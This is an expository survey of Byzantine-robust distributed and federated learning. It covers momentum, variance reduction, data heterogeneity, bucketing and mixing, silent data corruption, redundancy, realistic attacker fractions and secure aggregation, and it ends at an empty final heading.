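Karimireddy and colleagues tested worker momentum in 2021 by training ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants. Each honest participant used 32 images per round, and they compared momentum coefficients of β = 0, 0.9 and 0.99. They ran four attacks, two of which used small coordinated deviations. The main text lists five Byzantine participants for three of the attacks and 11 for the fourth, while the appendix lists 11 for all four.

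Without momentum, small deviations significantly reduced the accuracy of every rule, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved the coordinate-wise median, geometric median, trimmed mean and Krum, and the higher momentum setting made training more stable. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test, and under small deviations it came close to the accuracy of averaging without an attack. The results are reported as training curves, some from only two runs, so they are better evidence that momentum helps than of how much it helps. Momentum also often speeds up ordinary training, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the Byzantine participants.

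Ruan and colleagues separated the effects of noise and of differences between participants' data more carefully, by varying both while training a small network on MNIST with 17 participants and no attack. When each participant used one image per round and the data were similar, the robust rules did much worse than averaging without momentum and about as well with it. When participants used 64 images each but held very different data, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules still did worse than averaging. The theory predicts this, since the larger batches had already removed most of the noise.

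They then combined high noise with different data and made four of the 17 participants Byzantine. Momentum helped under all three attacks they tried, but the results were still worse than averaging over the honest participants alone. The same pattern appeared with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

### Other ways to reduce honest noise

Larger batches have the same effect as momentum on the noise in a single round. Each participant would need 19 times as many examples per round to match β = 0.9, and 199 times as many to match β = 0.99. Momentum reuses gradients already computed, so it needs only enough extra memory for one vector. However, larger batches avoid stale gradients and don't rely on the Byzantine participants staying the same. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives two ways around the memoryless limit, which are using momentum and increasing the batch size as training converges.

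Variance reduction makes more precise use of old gradients. Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*, proposed a method called Byrd-SAGA, in which every participant stores the latest gradient it has computed for each of its b samples. In each round, an honest participant:

1. draws one sample at random and computes its gradient at the current parameters;
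2. subtracts the stored gradient for that sample;
3. adds the average of all its stored gradients and sends the result;
4. replaces the stored gradient with the new one.

Near the end of training the parameters hardly move, so the new and stored gradients almost cancel. This leaves the average over all b samples, whichever one the participant drew. The participant gets nearly the precision of a full pass through its data while computing only one gradient per round.

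The server takes the geometric median of these vectors. Wu and colleagues bound its mean squared error by C² times the sum of the noise within each honest participant and the variation between honest participants. The constant C = 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) comes from Chen and colleagues' version of Minsker's lemma, and for ε = 0.2, C² is 7.1. The correction gradually removes the noise but not the variation. For strongly convex problems, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor. The main drawback is storage. A participant with 1,000 samples and a model of a million parameters needs about four gigabytes for its table, so the method is impractical for large neural networks.

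Later methods avoid the table. Karimireddy and colleagues add a correction to worker momentum. To compute it, each participant calculates two gradients per round on the same batch, one at the new parameters and one at the previous ones. The bound on the squared gradient then falls with the number of rounds T as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), so making it ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of 100. The theorem assumes that the individual noisy gradients, not just their average, change smoothly with the parameters.

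Other variance-reduced methods occasionally have participants compute the gradient over all their data, which takes a lot of computation when datasets are large. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) replaces these full passes with two layers of momentum and a variance correction, and also lets participants compress their messages. When only a sample of participants joins each round, a round may by chance contain a Byzantine majority. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* clips the differences between successive gradients to limit how far such a round can move the model.

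### Faster training and weaker assumptions

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats the server's output as a gradient with a bounded error and applies existing methods for that problem. On strongly convex problems, gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to L/μ, while the paper's accelerated method needs a number proportional to about √(L/μ). If L/μ is 100, the accelerated method needs about ten rounds for every 100 of gradient descent. However, it tolerates fewer Byzantine participants. In this example, when honest data differ as much as the theory allows, the tolerable fraction drops from the order of 1/100 to the order of 1/1,000.

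The paper's tests used logistic regression on MNIST with 40 honest participants. With similar data and one Byzantine participant, gradient descent took 1,038 rounds to reach its lowest error, 0.35% of the initial excess. The accelerated method reached almost the same level in 267 rounds. A third method, in which the server also uses a trusted approximation of the error function, needed 17. When one participant in five was Byzantine, all three methods stalled at 29% of the initial excess, and gradient descent reached that level in 11 rounds, as quickly as the accelerated method. The analysis does not cover worker momentum, so it doesn't yet combine this speed with momentum's protection against noise.

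Most of these theorems also assume that the gradient never changes faster than some fixed rate L. Even x⁴ violates this, because its curvature grows without limit. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, allow the rate of change to grow in proportion to the gradient's length. Their server aggregates worker momentum and then rescales the result to a fixed length, so no single round can move the model far. After K rounds, the smallest gradient length reached is of order K^(−1/4), plus a floor that vanishes when participants' data are alike. The K^(−1/4) term corresponds to the usual K^(−1/2) rate for the squared length. The theorem sets 1 − β to about 1/√K, which gives β = 0.99 for 10,000 rounds. Bolatov and colleagues add that the proof can be extended to noise with infinite variance.

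Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, prove similar results for Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has equal strength in all directions. They trained ResNet-18, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 participants, five of them Byzantine. All the methods used β = 0.9 and a version of the geometric median that first averages participants in pairs. Under an adaptive attack, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy and the next best optimiser, which uses only the signs of the aggregated momentum, reached 41.3%. Most of this gap arose because Muon trained faster. Without an attack the two reached 88.0% and 54.3%, so the attack lowered their accuracy by 14 and 13 points. When Muon and a simpler optimiser started from the same trained model, two attacks lowered Muon's accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.9 points less than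 the simpler optimiser's, and the first difference was within the margin of error.

The same paper includes a harder test of momentum and the geometric median together. In each round, the attacker tried four messages against the server's actual rule before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median and from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging. The participants held very different mixtures of image classes, which makes an attacker's messages harder to distinguish from honest ones, and momentum cannot remove this difficulty.

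## What if honest participants hold different data?

Random noise shrinks when participants average over more examples or more rounds, but differences in their data do not. If one hospital treats mostly children and the rest treat mostly adults, its gradient differs from theirs in much the same way every round, no matter how precisely the hospital computes it. These lasting differences, called heterogeneity, are normal in federated learning, and Byzantine participants can exploit them even when every honest gradient is exact.

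### An honest minority that looks like an attack

Suppose ten participants train a model with one parameter x, and the server knows that two of them are Byzantine. In every round, eight participants send the gradient x, which is zero at x = 0, and two send x − 5, which is zero at x = 5. The server cannot tell which of these explanations is true:

- The two unusual participants are Byzantine. All eight honest gradients equal x, so the best parameter is 0.
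- The two unusual participants are honest, and two of the other eight are Byzantine participants who copy the common gradient. The honest average is x − 1.25, so the best parameter is 1.25.

The server receives the same vectors from the same participants in both cases, so in one case it must finish at least 0.625 from the best parameter. In the previous section, recording who sent each value could distinguish two similar cases, because the honest extreme values came from everyone over time. Here the unusual values always come from the same two participants, so neither records nor extra rounds help. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a lower bound of this kind for every training algorithm.

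Differences in honest participants' data can also make the median inaccurate when nobody is Byzantine. Suppose 51 of 101 honest participants always send +1 and the other 50 always send −1. The average is about 0.01, but the median is +1 in every round, so its errors don't cancel. They did cancel over many rounds in an earlier example, where participants drew new signs each round.

### Measuring the differences

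Let gᵢ(x) be the gradient of honest participant i over all its data, and let g(x) be the average of the n − f honest gradients. The usual assumption is that at every x

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖g(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the honest participants. G² limits the disagreement that remains at the best parameters, where g(x) is zero. B² allows the disagreement to grow when the model is far from them. The bound ζ² in earlier sections is the special case with B = 0.

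In the second explanation above, the honest gradients differ by the same amounts at every x, so B = 0 and G² = 4.69. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a small least-squares problem in which a constant G² alone cannot bound the disagreement. One honest participant has gradient x, and another has gradient 0 because its data contain no information about x. Their average is x/2 and their disagreement is x²/4, which exceeds any constant when x is large enough. The disagreement equals ‖g(x)‖², so the assumption holds with G = 0 and B² = 1.

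The accuracy of the aggregation rule also matters. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced the coefficient κ used in earlier sections. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f received vectors,

‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²,

where V̄ is the average of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. The condition must hold for every such set because the server does not know which one is honest. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

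When participants send exact gradients, these two definitions together limit the squared error of the server's output to

κG² + κB² · ‖g(x)‖².

Gradient descent makes progress as long as this error is smaller than ‖g(x)‖². If κB² is below 1, it can therefore stall only where

‖g(x)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over a training run falls to this level at a speed proportional to 1 − κB². Byzantine participants may therefore slow training as well as limit its accuracy. It is an open question whether any algorithm can avoid this slowdown.

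### Why the limit can be less than half

With the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee when the Byzantine fraction reaches this limit. Below it, on strongly convex problems with curvature at least μ, the error can exceed its minimum by at least

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

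For small f this is of order (f/n)G²/μ, and it does not shrink with more data or more rounds. In the example with ten participants, where μ = 1, the formula gives 0.195. This is exactly the excess error at a distance of 0.625 from the best parameter, which is 0.625²/2.

With B² = 1, the limit on the fraction of Byzantine participants is a third instead of a half. Suppose that participants P, Q and R send the gradients x, 0 and x − z at parameter x, and that one of them is Byzantine. If P and Q are honest, the best parameter is 0. If Q and R are honest, it is z. Both pairs satisfy the assumption with G = 0 and B² = 1, so the server cannot tell which pair is honest. Since z can be any number, the error can be arbitrarily large. Q is honest in both cases, but its gradient is always 0 and carries no information, so the server is effectively choosing between one honest participant and one Byzantine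 participant.

For convex problems, Allouah and colleagues show that B² need not exceed 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest participant's error function. If L is ten times μ, this limit is 19, and with B² at 19 the guarantee holds only if fewer than one participant in 21 is Byzantine. The true B² may be much smaller.

They tested the limit in 2023 with logistic regression on MNIST. Each of ten honest participants held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine participants reversed the sign of their gradients. The server used the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, each after the mixing step described below. Training failed to converge with all four rules once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. The theorem would explain this if B² were about 2, but these rules do not achieve the smallest possible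 κ, so they may fail before the theoretical limit.

The error floor disappears if G = 0, meaning that some setting of the parameters suits every honest participant. One number cannot suit both groups in the ten-participant example, but a larger model could learn to treat children and adults differently. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the gradient then goes to zero despite Byzantine participants, provided that B² < 1/(60cε), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. Even with c = 1 and ε = 0.1, B² would have to be below 0.17, so the theorem applies only when honest participants' gradients differ mildly far from the optimum.

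### Bucketing

Rules such as Krum and the median do worse than the unavoidable error, because their κ stays near a constant even when f is small. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a step called bucketing that a server can add before any of them:

1. The server shuffles the n received vectors at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors each, with a smaller last bucket if necessary.
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
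4. It applies the robust rule to these averages.

In the example with 101 participants, about half the buckets of two contain one +1 and one −1, so they average 0. About a quarter average +1 and a quarter −1, so the median is almost always 0 instead of +1. The method resembles median-of-means, but the server draws new buckets in every round, so no honest participant is permanently grouped with a Byzantine one.

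Averaging inputs in buckets of size s divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s, but it can also multiply the Byzantine fraction by s. With 25 participants, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which five may be corrupt. Buckets of three give only nine averages, so five corrupt ones would be a majority. In the theory, s is therefore about ε_max/ε, where ε is the Byzantine fraction and ε_max is the largest such fraction the rule tolerates. With this choice, the expected squared error for Krum and the geometric median is of order ε times the honest variance, which is the best possible order.

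The 2020 paper tested buckets of two on MNIST, with the images sorted by digit so that each honest participant held only a few digits. In one test, nobody was Byzantine but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, the digits were equally common and five of 25 participants used an attack called mimic, in which all the Byzantine participants copy the vector of one honest participant. Every message in this attack is a genuine honest gradient, but the copied participant's data count too heavily. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

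| Rule | Rare digits, no attack | Same, with buckets | Mimic attack | Same, with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without buckets, models trained with Krum or either median learned only the two or three most common digits in the first test. Larger batches would not have helped, because each participant would still have seen only its own digits. When the researchers distributed the images at random, every rule kept at least 90% accuracy under the mimic attack, so the drops in accuracy in the table come from heterogeneity. The plain average did about as well as any robust rule in both tests, as expected when all the vectors are ordinary honest gradients.

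### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing depends on luck, since a bad shuffle can spread the Byzantine vectors over as many buckets as possible. *Fixing by Mixing* replaces the random groups with a fixed procedure called nearest-neighbour mixing:

1. For each received vector, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, including the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
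3. It applies a robust rule to the n averages.

Each average includes all but f of the inputs, so the averages share most of their inputs and lie close together. In the example with 101 participants, suppose the server prepares for ten Byzantine ones, so each average covers 91 vectors. A participant that sent +1 gets the average of 51 values of +1 and 40 of −1, which is 0.12. A participant that sent −1 gets −0.10. The median of these averages is 0.12, compared with 1 for the original values, and is close to the true average of 0.01.

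Byzantine vectors can enter these averages, but only if they are near enough. An honest vector always has n − f honest vectors to choose from, including itself, so a Byzantine vector that displaces one of them must be at least as close. The paper proves that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most

κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

If κ is a constant, κ′ is of order f/n, which is the best possible order. For the geometric median with 1,000 participants, ten of them Byzantine, the guaranteed error falls from 2.0 to 0.64 honest standard deviations. However, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that the bound is smaller than κ only when the Byzantine fraction is below κ/(8 + 9κ). This threshold is about 9% for κ = 4 and never exceeds a ninth. For the trimmed mean, whose κ is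 already of order f/n, the formula never gives a better guarantee. Mixing also takes time of order n²d, as Krum does.

The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing*, from 2023, show larger benefits than the theory predicts. The main test trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and very different mixtures of digits. The researchers ran five attacks, including mimic, false labels and small coordinated deviations. The table gives each method's accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most, in per cent:

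| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Averaging without an attack reached 98.0%, so even the best combination scored 19 points lower. Mixing did not always improve accuracy. Under small coordinated deviations, for instance, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. The test also put bucketing at a disadvantage, because buckets of two leave only nine averages, up to four of them corrupt. The accuracies are the highest reached at any point in training, and a real server could not identify that point without trusted test data.

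A server may not need a separate mixing step. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* describes a rule related to centred clipping with κ = 2f/(n − 3f). For 40 participants, two of them Byzantine, this rule guarantees an error of at most 0.34 times the standard deviation among honest participants, compared with 0.59 times for the trimmed mean.

### When the plain mean does better

All these limits assume that Byzantine participants can send anything. Peng and colleagues studied participants who can only falsify labels, and proved that the plain mean can have a better guarantee than robust rules in this case. Their example is a spam filter trained inside a large organisation, where a malicious user can mark spam as legitimate but cannot alter the training software.

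Suppose a fraction ε of the n participants are poisoned, and their gradients are never further than A from the honest average. The mean of all n gradients then differs from the honest average by at most εA, because it is (1 − ε) times the honest average plus ε times the poisoned average. Robust rules have an error proportional to ξ, the largest distance between any honest participant's gradient and the honest average. For the trimmed mean, it is of order εξ/(1 − 2ε), ignoring constants and the number of parameters. If A is no larger than ξ, the mean has the smaller bound, and its advantage grows with ε. At ε = 0.3 and A = ξ, the bounds on the squared error are 0.09ξ² for the mean and 0.56ξ² for the trimmed mean.

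Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that treats all participants alike can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of ε² · min(A², ξ²). The mean therefore has the best possible order of error when A is at most about ξ. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that robust rules are optimal against poisoning, but the two results are compatible because the Farhadkhani theorem puts no limit on A.

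In softmax regression, the gradient from one example is at most twice as long as the input, whatever the label. A false label can therefore turn the gradient in the wrong direction but cannot make it exceed this limit. The same limit applies to honest gradients. When each honest participant holds a single class, their gradients differ from one another by nearly as much as the limit allows, so A and ξ are of the same order.

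The experiments used ten participants, one of them poisoned. When each participant held a different digit or image class, the mean was the most accurate rule for softmax regression, a small network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean failed on both networks. No rule matched training without an attack, partly because the poisoned participant held every example of one class, so the model could not learn that class from the honest participants. In tests on MNIST with varying heterogeneity, the mean was best at the most extreme setting for every rate of false labels, but lost this advantage as the participants' data became more similar. With moderate heterogeneity in softmax regression, two robust rules were more accurate than the mean.

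*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the argument to networks without a server, where each participant takes a weighted mean of its neighbours' models. It also acknowledges that false labels are far from the worst possible attack. A single participant that can alter its messages still controls the mean completely, so the choice of rule depends on whether the system can prevent such tampering.

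### The cost to minorities

Most theorems are about the error averaged over honest participants, which can hide a large loss for a few of them. In the ten-participant example, suppose the two unusual participants are honest and have error function (x − 5)²/2, while the other honest participants have x²/2. If the server settles on x = 0 instead of 1.25, the average honest error rises by 0.78. The error rises by 5.47 for each unusual participant and falls by 0.78 for each of the other honest participants.

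A trimmed mean can reduce or remove an honest minority's influence even when nobody attacks. If all ten participants are honest, the best parameter is 1. A trimmed mean set to tolerate two Byzantine participants drops both unusual values and gives 0. If it is set to tolerate only one, it keeps one of those values and gives 0.625. The server can restore the minority's influence only by tolerating fewer Byzantine participants.

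In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue that this conflict affects nearly all robust rules. Some rules judge an update by its distance from a reference, such as the other updates or the participant's own. If the permitted distance is large enough for participants to learn from one another, it also allows a malicious update to do comparable harm. Other rules test how an update changes the model's error on data the participant already has. A hospital that has never seen a disease has the most to learn from an update about it, but has no data with which to check that update. The participants who can reliably detect bad updates therefore gain the least from collaboration.

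One reply is that a server doesn't have to identify every bad update if it limits their combined effect. Suppose B = 0, so honest gradients differ by fixed amounts. A participant that trains alone stops where its own gradient is zero. At that point, the squared length of the mean honest gradient is G², averaged over participants. With one Byzantine participant in 100, the relative of centred clipping described above reduces this to about 0.02G². Collaboration can therefore do much more good than harm when few participants are Byzantine. This answers the objection for the average participant, but not for a group small enough for the server to mistake it for an attack.

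Bucketing and mixing help some minorities. In the test with rare digits, bucketing raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%, largely because the model learned digits that the median alone had left out. But neither method can help the two unusual participants in the ten-participant example, because any rule that protects them when they are honest would give them the same influence if they were attackers.

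### Learning a weight for each participant

Some recent methods choose a separate weight for each participant. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, argue that after a server removes suspected attackers, some labels may be rare among the remaining participants, and equal weights then neglect those labels. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the parameters x and weights wᵢ that minimise

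w₁ℓ₁(x) + … + wₙℓₙ(x),

where ℓᵢ is participant i's error. The weights add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and at most a chosen number may be above zero. Each round has four steps:

1. The participants send their gradients, and the server uses the current weights to compute a trial model.
2. The participants report their errors and gradients at the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of participants whose gradients would reduce the weighted error, and lowers the weights of those that report large errors. It then sets the smallest weights to zero and enforces the cap.
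4. It updates the model with the new weights.

This takes two exchanges of messages per round instead of one, though Parsa and colleagues report that faster training can offset much of the added communication. In a test on MNIST where participants held very different data and 40% of them were malicious, the malicious participants' weights stayed low while the honest participants' weights settled at stable, larger values.

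The objective does not by itself protect minorities. With the ten participants above and at most eight non-zero weights, the server can bring the weighted error to zero by ignoring the two unusual participants and choosing x = 0. If it includes both of them with equal weights, the error is at least 2.34. Learned weights can balance labels among participants who broadly agree, but the same objective favours excluding those whose data do not fit.

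Wang and colleagues use a simpler weighting, which gives weight 1 to every vector within a radius τ of a starting guess and weight 0 to every other vector. Their rule sums the differences between the accepted vectors and the guess, divides by n, moves the guess by the result, and repeats. Under centred clipping, a group of distant vectors can keep pulling the result in one direction. Wang and colleagues prove that when the Byzantine fraction is small enough and all the distant vectors pull the same way, centred clipping's squared error is f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. That factor equals the smallest κ any rule can have, so centred clipping's error in this case is no larger than the best possible worst-case bound. The new rule improves on centred clipping by discarding obvious outliers, but it also discards honest outliers. Even when the guess is exactly the honest average, the radius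 in their theorem can exclude as many as f − 1 honest participants.

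## Do real training systems need these defences?

Median-type defences can lose accuracy even when every participant is honest, especially when participants hold different data. Whether they are worth the loss depends on who the participants are, how many of them an attacker could control, and whether the operator has an easier way to catch bad contributions. These conditions differ between a company's data centre, a fleet of phones, a network of strangers on the internet and a panel of human raters.

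### Faulty chips in a data centre

When one company owns every machine, the most likely Byzantine participant is a faulty chip. Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that gives a wrong result without an error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. In a job on about 32,000 processors, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to numerical errors and silent corruption. Such faults are routine in large runs, but if only a few machines among thousands are faulty at once, the faulty fraction ε is well below 1%.

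Ma and colleagues measured how faulty hardware affects training, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, and reset the faulty machine's parameters to the healthy values after every step. Some numbers inside the calculation were wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded about 5% of the gradient's length. When they let errors build up, the pre-training loss stayed similar to the healthy machine's, although the parameters drifted apart. In fine-tuning, some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in the loss, and a few of these ruined the model.

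A median would do little about a 5% error, because honest gradients computed from different examples usually differ by more than that. In large-model training, many machines also share the work of computing one gradient and exchange intermediate results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) warns that this communication spreads errors from machine to machine. The server then has no separate vector from the faulty machine to discard.

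Operators rerun suspicious work instead. The *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a system that immediately repeats any step with unusual metrics and compares checksums from each device to find the faulty one. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. ByteDance runs small test workloads with known correct results. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that detects potentially harmful updates and recomputes the latest step, which worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

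Rerunning adds little overhead because it is rare, but unlike a median, it relies on harmful faults producing visible symptoms. *TrainSDC* (2026) cautions that the largest immediate deviations are not always the most harmful, since some of them fade while other errors bias later updates.

### Computing every gradient several times

Redundant computation doesn't need an alarm either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *DRACO*, revived the majority vote that Blanchard and colleagues had set aside as too expensive. In the simpler of their two schemes:

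1. The server divides the machines into groups of r = 2f + 1 and gives every machine in a group the same examples.
2. Each machine sends the sum of its gradients.
3. The server takes the majority answer in each group and adds up the winners.

With 45 machines, two of them Byzantine, there are nine groups of five. Even if both bad machines are in the same group, its three honest machines outvote them. In general, r copies can correct (r − 1)/2 bad ones, and the paper proves that no method can recover the exact sum with fewer copies.

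DRACO produces the same model as training without an adversary, so the defence adds no error even when gradients are heavy-tailed or high-dimensional, or when data differ between machines. But protecting against one bad machine triples the work, and protecting against ten in 100 requires computing every gradient 21 times. By comparison, replays and rollbacks made up about 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5. DRACO also requires honest machines to produce identical results. The server must be able to give the same data to several machines, which is possible in a data centre but not with private data on phones.

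*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Li, Xiao and Skoglund, 2025) combines redundancy with a median-type rule. Each participant holds several overlapping portions of the data and sends a weighted sum of their gradients. If everyone held all the data, the honest vectors would be identical and the median would be exact. With less overlap, the honest vectors are still closer together than they would be with none, which reduces the error that Byzantine participants can cause. The server recovers the gradient only approximately, but needs fewer copies of the data than DRACO.

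Median-type rules are also fast enough to use in a data centre. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) added them to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and measured an overhead of 19% for Multi-Krum and 43% for Bulyan. It first had to patch TensorFlow, which let any machine run code on any other, because a Byzantine worker could otherwise have overwritten the model directly and bypassed the aggregation rule. The rules can also speed up training when there are no attackers. Because they tolerate garbled vectors, the system could use a faster network protocol that loses data, and it ran six times as fast as ordinary TensorFlow on a congested network.

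### How many phones could an attacker control?

Federated learning on phones accepts updates from devices that the operator does not own. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on this setting assumes far too many attackers. Papers on attacks had allowed up to 25% of participants to be malicious, and papers on defences up to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

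To send arbitrary vectors, an attacker has to break into the software on the phones. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker must then evade Android's abuse checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training code. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that anyone with this much access could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. They estimate that an attacker could realistically use at most about 0.01% of phones to send arbitrary vectors, or 0.1% to supply false data. These estimates come from surveys and discussions with experts rather than from observed attacks. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01% is still 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

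They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. Their strongest attack trains the model to do worse on real data, then adjusts the length of the resulting update to get past the server's defence. The table gives the accuracy of plain averaging in per cent:

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of participants | Arbitrary vectors, 0.01% of participants |
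|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper calls plain averaging "highly robust" at these levels, but that is hard to reconcile with the last column. With 0.01% of participants compromised, a random sample of 50 would include an attacker in only about one round in 200, yet accuracy on two of the datasets fell by nine or ten percentage points.

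The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of participants compromised, attacks on robust rules mostly lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Norm bounding, which clips long updates and then averages, protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did, without reducing accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants holding different data, averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%. The geometric median reached 84.6%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. So a phone system needs some limit on each update, but it does not need a median when attackers are this rare. Norm bounding relies on that rarity, because a large minority can still push the average in one direction with updates of permitted length.

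### Fake phones are cheaper than hacked ones

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts, and much of the later disagreement depends on whether that is true. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) adds 240 fake participants to 1,200 genuine ones, so a sixth of the total are fake. That is more than 1,000 times the fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for attackers who send arbitrary vectors. The attack defeats existing defences even though the attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses or what data the genuine participants hold.

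*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes an attacker between these extremes, who hacks a few real devices and trains a generative model on their data to produce more data. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes the need for attackers to communicate. In tests on six datasets, attackers who shared a goal but worked separately got past eight defences. Not having to communicate makes an attack easier to organise, but somebody still has to control the participants.

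*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview, observes that an attacker normally has to control nearly half the participants to manipulate a median, but that a single participant can do it by creating fake identities. The median therefore also depends on trusting whatever system checks that participants are separate people or devices. If that system works, attackers are probably rare enough for norm bounding to suffice, and if it fails completely, the median fails too. The median is most useful when the checks are imperfect and fake participants remain a substantial minority.

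In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested published attacks under more practical conditions and found that many became unstable or ineffective. They calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 participants at random, an attacker must control at least 71 to have a 99% chance of getting four picked in a given round. Their survey of 14 federated-learning platforms lists a robust rule such as Krum or Bulyan for only three.

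Federated learning between hospitals or banks has few participants, so a single bad one can be a large share of the total, such as 10% in a group of ten hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it unlikely that these participants would send arbitrary vectors, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. They also report that false data are "completely ineffective" in this setting, even against plain averaging. That cannot hold everywhere, since Yin and colleagues found in 2018 that mislabelled data on two of 40 machines lowered the accuracy of averaging by 11 percentage points. An operator who relies on contracts has to trust every partner's staff and security, whereas a median works as long as a majority of partners are honest and have similar enough data.

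### Why secure aggregation conflicts with medians

Secure aggregation hides each phone's update from the server because an update can reveal private data. In a common form, each pair of phones agrees on a random vector, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Every message then looks random, but the random vectors cancel when the server sums the messages.

The total is enough to compute an average but not a median. Three phones that send 1, 1 and 1 have the same total as three that send 0, 0 and 3, but the medians are 1 and 0. Trimming, Krum and covariance-based filtering can't be computed from the total either.

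There are several partial solutions:

- The phones can compute a geometric median through repeated secure averages, as in the method of Pillutla and colleagues, but the server must trust them to calculate their own weights honestly.
- The server can run secure aggregation within small groups and take the median of the group averages. It then learns more about each phone, and one bad phone can spoil a whole group.
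- Each phone can prove cryptographically that its update is no longer than a limit, without revealing the update. If the limit depends on the median length of all updates, the overview of fake identities warns that an attacker can loosen it by registering many participants that send long updates.

The conflict does not arise everywhere. Only four of the nine industrial platforms surveyed by Chen, Zhao and colleagues offer secure aggregation.

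### Training language models with strangers

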